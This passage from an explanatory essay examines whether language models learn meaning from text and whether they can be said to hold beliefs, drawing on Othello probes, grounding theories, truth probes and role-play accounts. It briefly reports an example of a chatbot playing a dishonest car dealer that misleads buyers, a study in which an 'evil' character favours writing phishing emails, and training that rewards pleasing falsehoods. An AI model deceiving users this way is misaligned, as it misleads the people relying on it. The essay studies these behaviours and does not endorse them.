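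That prediction failed within the year. The blogger Gwern Branwen ran the prompts through GPT-3, which was also trained only on text. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on the debate, reports that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right. The model may well have seen "three plus five equals eight" in training, but OpenAI's tests show that memorisation was not the whole explanation. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found 17.

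GPT-3 also gave reasonable advice about the bear, although Branwen had to write the prompt carefully. *To Dissect an Octopus* defends Bender and Koller by arguing that the bear was meant to illustrate how B would cope with something new and anticipate what A needed, and that roughly recalling official advice on wildlife is much less impressive. This was a fair reply in 2020. Today's assistants give sensible advice about unfamiliar emergencies without careful prompting, but most of them have been trained on more than text, so they are not a clean test of the original claim.

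GPT-2's failures were weak evidence. It had learned to continue web pages, which don't only state truths. People write about black sheep and blue bananas because these are unusual, so a model that knew the usual colour of bananas might still predict "blue". The essay argues that a system can have an ability that its next-word predictions don't show, and that this applies to GPT-2's bad advice as much as to its successes.

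At the 2020 conference, Koller said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that has been trained only on form. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, no number of successes can refute the claim. The prediction about arithmetic was more useful because it could be proved wrong.

### Whether training data contains only form

Public code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should produce for a given input. Suppose a file defines a function called "twice" that doubles a number, and a model has to predict what comes after

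assertEquals(twice(7),

The best prediction is 14, and predicting reliably for new functions requires working out what they do. Bender and Koller accept that a learner might pick up the meaning of Java from unit tests, but they say its developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form. *To Dissect an Octopus* answers that the learner needs no special equipment, because evaluating the function is part of predicting the next token. The essay is right, so the Java example counts against the argument it was meant to illustrate.

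It is harder to argue that meaning can be learned from text alone for English than for code. A comment under a recipe might report that the cake collapsed when the cook left out the eggs. This connects an instruction with a result, as a unit test does, but the comment only describes the cake, whereas a unit test can contain the program's actual output, such as 14, because that output is itself made of symbols.

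Gyges points out that developers train today's leading models on images and sound, on whether code runs, on the results of automatic proof checkers and on people's judgements of their answers. The claim that training data contains only form is therefore false of these models. Bender and Koller had already said that a system could conceivably learn meaning from form combined with other data, "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". In 2026 Bender conceded that models trained on images paired with text may meet the definition in an "extremely thin way".

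A photograph of a dog shows what its caption is about but seldom why anyone wrote it, so "thin" is a fair description in one respect. Human ratings, however, give direct evidence of intent, because a person who prefers one answer to another is often judging whether it did what the user wanted. The 2020 argument therefore doesn't apply to the assistants that most people use, and denying that they learn meaning requires another argument.

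### What a learner can work out from text

The general claim about learning is still worth testing on systems trained only on text. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, human thought produced the text, so some of the structure of that thought may be recoverable from the text. They also mention that in dynamical systems, measuring one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions.

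Bender and Koller appeal to how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from television or radio. Toddlers learn words best when they and an adult are attending to the same thing. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show what a system that processes trillions of words can learn.

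A small calculation shows how much structure could contribute. Suppose a language has twelve colour words, for twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle. With no information, there are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to match words to hues. Now suppose the octopus has worked out which colours are neighbours, perhaps because people write "reddish orange" more often than "reddish green". Only 24 matchings keep all the neighbours together, because the circle can start at any of 12 hues and run in either of two directions. The number of yes-or-no answers that he still needs has fallen sharply:

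before: log₂ 479,001,600 ≈ 28.8

after: log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6

If A then shows him something red and something orange, he can name all twelve hues.

*To Dissect an Octopus* tells a similar story. The octopus learns from text where every colour word lies on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool. When he swims ashore and A shows him what "light" and "warm" look like, he can immediately use "lavender" correctly. He learned the word, in the essay's phrase, "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender accepted during the conference that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could combine it with the structure in text "to get a long ways". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how large the toehold must be, which is a question of fact.

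Defenders can still argue that the missing 4.6 answers are the essential part. Without them, the octopus hasn't connected any word to any hue. The neighbour relations don't establish that the words are about colours, since the months of the year also form a circle of twelve. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes the more general objection that shared structure alone cannot determine what a representation is about, because things that share a structure are so easy to find.

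### Colours, directions and photographs

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether text-only models recover the structure of colour. They compared the models' vectors for colour words with the words' positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. They placed the words in that space using 330 colour chips that 51 speakers of American English had named. The two structures corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

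Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick also studied directions. They built small grids of text characters, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". The prompt gave a few labelled grids, and the model had to label a new one. GPT-3 could do this for new grids and for related directions missing from the examples, but smaller models could not. GPT-3 still generalised when the experimenters rotated all the directions, so that "north" no longer pointed up and remembering that north is at the top of a map would not have helped.

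In the colour version, the prompt paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows (pure red is 255, 0, 0). GPT-3 did well at giving codes for other colours. However, the web has many lists of colour names and their codes, so some of this success may come from memorisation.

These models are now several generations old, and newer work has found both more structure and clearer limits. In 2025, Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers ran a test similar to the photograph test. They took vectors from separate language and vision models and matched the two sets using only the distances within each, without any labelled pairs. The matches were better than chance for many small sets of categories, such as cats, ships and lorries. This is possible because real categories are irregularly spaced, unlike the twelve hues on the circle,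 so fewer wrong matchings fit. The photograph test seemed ridiculous in 2020 and can now be partly passed, though counting jumping dogs this way is still far from possible.

Also in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models agreed closely with people on properties that don't depend on the senses, less closely on sensory ones, and least on those involving bodily movement. Models trained on images did better on visual properties. Text therefore seems to carry some kinds of information about the world much better than others.

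### Othello

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and trapping a line of the opponent's discs flips them. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated Othello games. Its input was a list of move names, with no board, rules or information about which squares were next to each other. After training, its predicted move was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

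The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate networks, to predict from the model's internal vectors whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when the model was untrained.

A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, the researchers altered the model's vectors until the probe indicated that a particular disc had flipped. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could lead to it. For reachable boards, the average number of wrong predictions fell from 2.68 to 0.12.

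This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a system trained on sequences of symbols can learn only about those sequences. The lists of moves never included the board, but the board determines which moves are legal, and the model recovered it. However, the researchers had to train the probes on correct boards, so they supplied the link between vectors and squares, much as A did for the octopus on land.

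Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard extended the experiment in 2025 to seven language models. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with accuracies of up to 99%. But in the same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained further to report the board often gave a wrong board on which the same next moves were legal. The model had apparently kept the information it needed to predict moves and represented the rest less accurately. A text predictor might similarly learn about the world only as far as this helps with prediction.

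### A proof about the limits of text

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the problem mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can find out which equalities a truthful author would assert, such as 2 + 3 = 5. It must represent each expression so that two expressions have the same representation exactly when they have the same value. It doesn't have to discover what the values are.

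Meaning can be learned from text alone in a language where every expression has a fixed value. The learner can go through all expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first expression equal to it. But in some languages, an expression's value depends on context, as when "x + 1" has one value after "x = 3" and another after "x = 7". For some of these languages, the task is uncomputable, meaning that no program can do it in every case. Roughly, this is because two expressions may agree in every context the learner has checked and still differ in the next.

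The proof supports only a much weaker form of the claim that text is not enough. Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not provide enough signal to *fully* reproduce semantic relations. This leaves open the possibility of learning nearly all the relations that ever matter, and human speakers don't have a perfect command of an infinite language either. Text also contains clues other than assertions. In 2022 Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved that, if writers avoid redundancy, a perfect model of their text contains enough information to determine which sentences follow from which.

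### Meaning as a role among concepts

Some critics reject the definition of meaning instead. Piantadosi and Hill argue that what a word refers to is often a small part of what it means. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist. People who know what a postage stamp is would recognise one made of glass, or one the size of a house, even if they had never considered such a thing, because they know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery.

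Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of a concept is largely its role in relation to other concepts. For example, f = m × a connects force, mass and acceleration, and most people who use these concepts could say little about what mass ultimately is. A text-only model can learn such relations. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role. On their account, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as how coconuts look, but has other parts.

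Bender and Koller reply that defining meaning as only a network of relations within language leaves out the function of language, which is to convey intents. The disagreement is about what to call "meaning", since both sides can agree that the octopus knows how people use the word "coconut" in sentences and that he couldn't find a coconut on a beach.

Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, gives another reason to doubt that relations are enough. The linguist Christopher Manning observed that a person who has never encountered a shehnai learns something from being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt replies that the comparison helps only someone who already understands words like "oboe". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 about trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads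 only to more unknown symbols.

The dictionary example shows how a learner might fail to get started, but a very large body of text constrains what its words could be about more than the example implies. Durt also argues that a machine that only processes numbers cannot learn what the numbers represent. By the same argument, the brain could not learn about colours, since it receives only electrical pulses from the eyes and the pulses themselves are not coloured. The pulses are connected to colours at least partly through their causes, and text also has causes.

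### Words and their histories

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to words in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Suppose that ants crawling in the sand happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern isn't about anyone. Now suppose that Luke, who has just read the same sentence in a short article, sends it to a friend. His message makes a false claim about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong, but his word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to him.

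This approach, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In Putnam's best-known example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on Earth and on the distant planet say exactly the same things about "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on the other planet. The example is also a problem for the view that relations between words fix what they refer to, since those relations are the same on both planets.

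The words in a language model's training text have histories like that of "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words can refer to things even if the model has no contact with the world, and that what matters is whether the model belongs to the community of speakers. They think it plausibly does but leave the question open. They treat reference as a separate question from learning, because a word can refer to something whether or not its user has learned the connection.

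The distinction limits what their argument can show. If someone photocopies Luke's message, the name on the copy still refers to Peano, but the photocopier understands nothing. Externalism gives a good reason to treat a chatbot's sentences as true or false rather than as patterns in sand, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the system represents Peano.

### The causes and functions of internal states

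Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, of the various things people call grounding, the one that matters for whether meaning can be learned from text alone is referential grounding, a connection between an internal state and what it is about. Linking a word to images or sensations does not by itself provide this connection, because the images or sensations must also be connected to the world.

They support this with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does. A network trained on recordings from millions of people would associate "coconut" with the look, weight and taste of coconuts. But it would still have learned only from records of people's contact with the world, as a language model does. On this view, adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. This counts against the claim that a text-only model cannot be grounded,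 and against Gyges's assumption that training on images is enough to ground one.

They argue that a causal connection and the right kind of history are necessary. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke from a smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything. Neurons in the visual system can misrepresent because evolution selected them for responding to edges. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and firing when there is no edge is an error.

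Language models are causally connected to the world through the people who wrote their training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on a similar chain of testimony. A history that gives the models a function concerning the world is harder to find, because pretraining selects them for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that post-training can supply such a function. If raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and a false statement then counts as a misrepresentation.

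This depends on what raters reward. Raters sometimes prefer a false answer, as in the ketchup example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, so training may select for answers that people like. Training on whether code runs is a better case, since the program works or fails regardless of anyone's opinion. Also, even if a whole model has a function, that doesn't establish the content of any one of its states. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the 2026 version of the account requires an internal state itself to have a selection history that gives it the function of carrying information about the world. Showing this for "coconut" would require finding the relevant state and tracing what training selected it for. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

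### Communicative intent

Even a model with grounded internal states might not meet Bender and Koller's definition, which requires communicative intents. To understand someone, a model has to recover that person's intent, but it doesn't need intents of its own. For example, a model could know that "It's cold in here" is often a request to shut the window, even if it doesn't want the window shut. Philosophers draw a related distinction between what an expression means in a language and what a speaker means by it, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies that distinction to this debate.

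Whether a model recovers intents is largely testable. When a user makes a vague request and the assistant does what the user had in mind, the assistant has retrieved the intent i given the expression e, in the ordinary sense of "retrieve". A defender can answer that it has only computed a suitable response, but then "retrieve" must require more than reliably getting the intent right, and the 2020 definition doesn't specify what more is required.

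The claim that a model's own sentences express intents is more contentious. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disputes Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion on the question of intention. Under externalism, Luke can refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, but Luke still intends to refer to someone. So a critic can accept all the externalists' claims about the histories of words and still hold that a model's outputs are meaningless, because the model has no such intention.

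Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection and replied that the intention can't be very demanding, because small children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities. They say a speaker needs, at most, an implicit intention to use a word as others do. Piantadosi and Hill go further and argue that a model's sentences have a kind of intent whenever they arise from an internal representation of what they mean. In 2022 they also thought large models probably did some implicit planning, and today's assistants plainly pursue goals over many steps. A language model is somewhere between ants, which don't intend to conform to English usage, and Luke, who does. Deciding where requires a view about what it takes to have a mental state.

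## When it is correct to say that a model believes something

A belief is a state that represents something as true and guides inference and action accordingly. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six will set out by half past five, and will expect a friend who leaves for the shop at seven to come home without milk. Saying that a language model "believes" something suggests that it has a state like this.

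The computer scientist Murray Shanahan uses two short conversations to examine words like "knew". Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice could naturally say that Bob and BOT both knew. But the two answers came about very differently, and Shanahan doubts that "knew" means the same thing in both cases.

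### Shanahan's objection

When Bob answers, he understands that a person has asked him something and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask somebody else or argue the point. The bare language model inside BOT only assigns probabilities to the next token. Shanahan argues that the model is really answering a question about which words are likely to follow the text of Alice's question, and that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, a person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" does not state a fact that anyone could know.

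In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that the earlier argument was about how to use the word "believes", and rejected some readers' conclusion that a system that predicts tokens can never have beliefs. An answer that would justify saying a person believes something does not always justify saying the same about a program. For Shanahan, the word's original use is for creatures that change what they do and say after finding something out. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and report back, which a simple chat program can't do.

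The objection weakens as developers add parts to the bare model. A program that accepts images can tell whether the pot is full if someone sends a photograph. A program that searches the web can check where Burundi is and correct itself, and a robot with a camera can go and look in the pot. Shanahan thinks "belief" needs fewer caveats with each addition. Many of today's assistants can search the web and process images, so the objection has much less force against the systems people use.

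The argument is incomplete even for the bare model. A prisoner in a windowless cell can't check where Burundi is, but still has beliefs about it. Shanahan could reply that the prisoner learned to check things earlier in life. In that case, belief depends on how the prisoner's state arose and what it does now, and the fact that a model predicts tokens settles neither. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a model may keep track of what is true because this helps it predict, as the Othello model did with the board.

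### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We can work from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, or by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and goals would do. Dennett called the third way the intentional stance. Chess players take this stance when they say that a program wants to protect its queen.

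John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, also wrote in 1979 that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when this "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person" (quoted in Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*).

A stronger view, interpretationism, is that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. A good explanation is simple and makes accurate predictions in many circumstances, including hypothetical ones. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is no simpler than explaining the fall by gravity, and it predicts less. But saying that someone bought a coffee because they wanted one is far simpler than describing every cell in their body.

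On this view, Alice needs more than one answer before she can say that BOT believes Burundi is south of Rwanda. BOT should also give the right answer in Portuguese, correct a user who names Tanzania instead, and direct a driver going south from Kigali to the Burundian border. A program that had stored only one sentence would fail these tests. Today's leading assistants can do all this, so interpretationists have good reason to say that these assistants believe it.

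Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether one can predict a model's behaviour in less familiar cases by attributing beliefs to it. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who the werewolf is. For each case, they asked a model for 16 separate outputs, namely a numerical probability, two ratings and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

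If the model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, that one number should predict all 16 outputs. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model decides to act. They estimated α and β for each kind of decision and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. For example, if β = 1 and α = 0.69, the model is equally likely to act or not when z is one third. A larger β makes the choice depend more sharply on z.

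Some of the decisions presented the same problem in different words. In one version, the model had to act if the probability of an event, z, was above one third. In another, missing a real case counted as twice as bad as a false alarm. A third version offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one point if it didn't. The bet is worth taking when 2z > 1 − z, which again means z > 1/3. A model that had a coherent belief and followed its instructions would make the same choice each time.

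Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the other outputs together.

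This is strong evidence that what a capable model reports and what it chooses are connected. However, a hospital's risk calculator could pass a similar test if it based 16 outputs on one score calculated from a patient's age and blood pressure. Interpretationists can say that the calculator has a very simple kind of belief, as McCarthy was willing to say of thermostats. They can add that the language models' coherence is much broader. When Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of their formula in two areas, it still made accurate predictions for the best models in the third. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all these results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

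The philosopher Keith Frankish would attribute less to a chatbot. His *What are large language models doing?* (2024) points out that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something. Jessica's May 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, summarises his proposal as saying that a language model only wants to play a conversational game. BOT would then answer "Burundi" because it is a good move, whereas Bob answers because he wants Alice to know. Frankish adds that people's opinions also show in what they do when they aren't talking. This clearly distinguished people from chat-only programs, but the difference is much less clear now that models also edit files and operate other software.

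### Belief-like states inside a model

Behaviour alone may not be enough for belief. An enormous table with a suitable reply for every possible conversation would behave like a believer, although it would only look up replies. On representational accounts, a belief requires an internal state that has the right content and functions as a belief. To believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda, BOT would need an internal state that represents this, and it would have to use that state when, for example, it plans a route.

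Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects that the model should know about, the state mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: if it marks "Burundi is south of Rwanda" as true, it also marks "Rwanda is north of Burundi" as true and "Burundi is not south of Rwanda" as false.
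- Uniformity: the same kind of state does this for geography, arithmetic and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state to decide what to output.

In an early study from 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's internal vectors whether a sentence was true. The probes did well on test sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanied truth in the original sentences.

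Testing for coherence alone doesn't solve this problem, because many other properties are coherent too. For instance, a probe might detect whether most Westerners believe a sentence. But the failure of these particular probes to find a belief-like state doesn't show that the models lacked one.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found better evidence that models use such states. They identified directions in a model's vector space that separated true from false statements, and showed that moving the vectors along these directions could change whether the model classified a statement as true. But the direction for ordinary sentences about cities differed from the one for negated sentences, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. A model could still track truth in several ways, in which case it might have beliefs without a single "true" marker.

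In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, but they find the evidence that models have dispositions to act inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's later experiment strengthens the case for dispositions. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour could reveal much about a model's beliefs, partly because nobody can pay a model for winning a bet. Smolin and Wilder offered only imaginary bets, and the strongest models still chose consistently.

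### Libraries and librarians

Alice can also learn where Burundi is from an atlas, and nobody thinks the atlas believes it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology" that, like libraries and printing presses, passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism.

Lederman and Mahowald show that comparing a model to a library can explain how it produces new sentences. A copied name still refers to the same person, as "Peano" does on a photocopy of Luke's message. A program could take a sentence from a biography of Shakespeare and swap his name for another at random. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful. The name and the structure both come from human writers, so the program needs no beliefs or intentions of its own. The same explanation works for BOT's answer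 about Burundi.

Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a new name for them and give true facts about them. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died during the reaction that ended the Terror. This sounds like Robespierre, but presumably no earlier writer had called him by that name, so its reference couldn't have come from the training text. A simple explanation is that the system intended the name to refer to Robespierre, which a library could not do.

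A defender of the library view can look for another human source of the reference, such as the person who wrote the prompt. But Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. They consider the reader the most promising source, but readers can also interpret the ants' pattern in the sand, which isn't about anyone. And if *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* is right, "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone either.

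The system may also not have settled on a character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the example of a guessing game in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, because it had not chosen one at the start.

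The same could be true of Marion Starlight. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also served on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If regenerating the reveal sometimes produced Saint-Just, it would be hard to maintain that the system had intended Robespierre all along.

Models sometimes make a choice before they act on it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can record a choice and keep to it. The library comparison therefore works well for the answer about Burundi, but less well for systems that form a plan and carry it out.

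### Role play

Shanahan and colleagues attribute beliefs to the characters that a language model plays. They compare the model to an improvising actor who can play an enormous number of parts. BOT's instructions call for a knowledgeable assistant, and such an assistant would say "Burundi". In their view, it is the character, not the model, that believes Burundi is south of Rwanda. They also deny that the model has a true voice or opinions of its own apart from those of its characters.

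This account helps distinguish between kinds of false statements. A chatbot that is making things up should give very different answers when its response is regenerated several times, whereas a model that has learned something false and is playing an honest character should make the same mistake each time.

A character may also be deceptive, as in one example where a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer. If a buyer knows a car's mileage, the dealer misleads them about its age, and if they know its age, the dealer misleads them about its mileage. A person can expose the deception by playing both buyers in separate conversations. None of these tests requires the model itself to have beliefs. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) similarly compares learning from a chatbot with learning from fiction.

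Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models without post-training and warned that the distinction between the model and its characters might not hold after post-training. Beckmann and Butlin argue that post-training has since made the helpful assistant an unusually stable character. They describe a study in which researchers had models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal vector for each. In one model, Gemma 2 27B, four directions explained 70% of the variation among these vectors. The most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. The characters therefore correspond to measurable differences inside a model and aren't only in the user's imagination.

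"Role play" is also an odd description if there is nobody behind the role. When Bob plays Macbeth, he doesn't believe that he is king of Scotland, and he stops acting as if he were when the play ends, because he has beliefs of his own. If a chatbot's character always treats Burundi as south of Rwanda, and there is no different belief underneath, it is unclear in what sense the character's belief is pretended. Shanahan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that once a system can send emails, the difference between acting and playing a character who acts begins to look "a little moot".

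Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the characters and their minds can be real patterns in a conversation, whereas some philosophers regard the characters as projections in the user's mind.

### Who or what has the belief

Someone who says "the AI believes it" could mean the model's weights, the character the model is playing, the whole product, or the people who wrote the training text. Which one they mean matters when the same model expresses opposite opinions.

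Suppose a company runs two chatbots on the same model, with one system prompt calling for a supporter of free buses and the other for an opponent. One chatbot argues that free buses pay for themselves, and the other argues that they waste money. Both use the same weights, so attributing either opinion to the weights would give wrong predictions for the other chatbot. The characters do have opposite opinions, and these predict what each will say about parking fees. Each product also has a stable opinion, but only until the company changes its system prompt. The people who wrote the training text probably included both supporters and opponents of free buses, and neither chatbot's opinion shows which view was more common among them.

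Human debaters often have a private opinion about the side they argue for, but Beckmann and Butlin report some evidence that a model playing a character does not. A 2026 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that an internal direction distinguishing true from false claims depended on which character a model was playing. Another study found a direction that tracks how much a model "likes" a task. When the model played its normal assistant character, this direction responded strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but when it played an evil character, the direction responded strongly to phishing. These states seem to belong to the characters, though a model may have other states that stay the same across characters.

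The instability of models' apparent beliefs is a practical problem for researchers who want to detect lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach to belief but warns that it is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

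A character can also be wrong when the model's weights contain the right answer. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup plays a helpful assistant and claims that France, the 2018 winners, are the current champions. A model trained in 2024 could make the same claim while playing a football fan in 2019. If the user drops the role play and asks who won in 2022, the newer model can say Argentina because its weights contain the answer, even though its character was unaware of it. The older model can't, because its weights lack that information.

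A product that ran the older model with a search tool could still get the answer right. The people who wrote in 2018 that France were world champions had a true belief. The older model's claim is false, but neither the product nor those writers made the mistake. So a model's errors can't all be copied from its training text.

Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much a model's belief depends on its weights and how much on the particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, but outputs after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those after another. The models' beliefs about a case were therefore partly shared across conversations and partly formed within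 each one.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as one conversation partner. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. On this view, the same partner can continue after the company switches to a different model. Beckmann and Butlin count the new model as a new mind, because it has to process the conversation again and build its own internal states. If the company switched models just after Claude wrote "His hunger", the new model might not end the line with "rabbit". The disagreement makes little difference to beliefs stated in the transcript, such as that a meeting is on Thursday, but it matters for unwritten plans and beliefs.

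### Whether to use human terms

Human terms are short and familiar. Jessica, who writes on Gelman's blog, quotes McCarthy's 1983 defence of anthropomorphism "when it says something that cannot as conveniently be said some other way". "The dog wants to go out" is useful even to people with no theory of the dog's mind. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica's satirical dialogue from January 2026, shows what can happen without such terms. A speaker mentions a model's "beliefs" and the audience objects. The speaker tries "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability representations", but somebody objects to each, and the talk is nearly over before the speaker reaches any results.

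The speaker's best reply is that people's beliefs are messy too. People's answers depend on how a researcher asks, and often don't explain their decisions. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect consistency from a model, but showing that a particular model is consistent enough requires evidence such as Smolin and Wilder's.

Critics are right that human terms carry assumptions. If a plumber knows how to fit a valve, people assume that the plumber also knows what will fit behind the sink. In a comment on Jessica's May post, a reader who used a language model for home repairs reported that it gave expert advice alongside steps that were physically impossible, given details they had already discussed. Saying that the model "knows plumbing" would have hidden these errors. Defenders of such terms can reply that people's knowledge has gaps too, and that "knows" does no harm if someone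 has checked how far the model's ability extends. That condition is reasonable, but people often use the word without checking.

The word "belief" need not imply a kind of consciousness, though another commenter objected that it does. Most accounts of belief concern what a state represents and does, and interpretationists explicitly do not require conscious experience.

Chalmers offers a compromise, the "quasi-belief", which is a state that works like a belief for the purpose of interpreting behaviour, whether or not it is a real belief. This lets researchers study what models treat as true without first settling the philosophical question. Congdon (2025) replies in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. More experiments may not be enough to decide this, because disputes about these systems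 stem from deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, as Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

Jessica suggests marking doubtful terms, for instance by writing "so-called reasoning" or "fake thinking trace" for the text that a model produces before its answer. "So-called" leaves open whether the text is reasoning. Calling it "fake" adds an unverified assumption, and a doubtful one, since Smolin and Wilder found that this text affects the probabilities a model gives afterwards. However, the text can affect the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

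It is often better to say exactly what the evidence supports, even if that takes more words. Instead of "the assistant believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda", a writer can say "the assistant treated Burundi as south of Rwanda throughout the conversation, including when it planned the route", which anyone with the transcript can check.

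## How human terms affect users and researchers

Some critics object to human terms because of what the terms do to people. This objection doesn't depend on whether it is true that a model believes something. A chatbot might really know a great deal about medicine, and the word "knows" might still lead a patient to trust it about the one thing it gets wrong. The argument has three steps:

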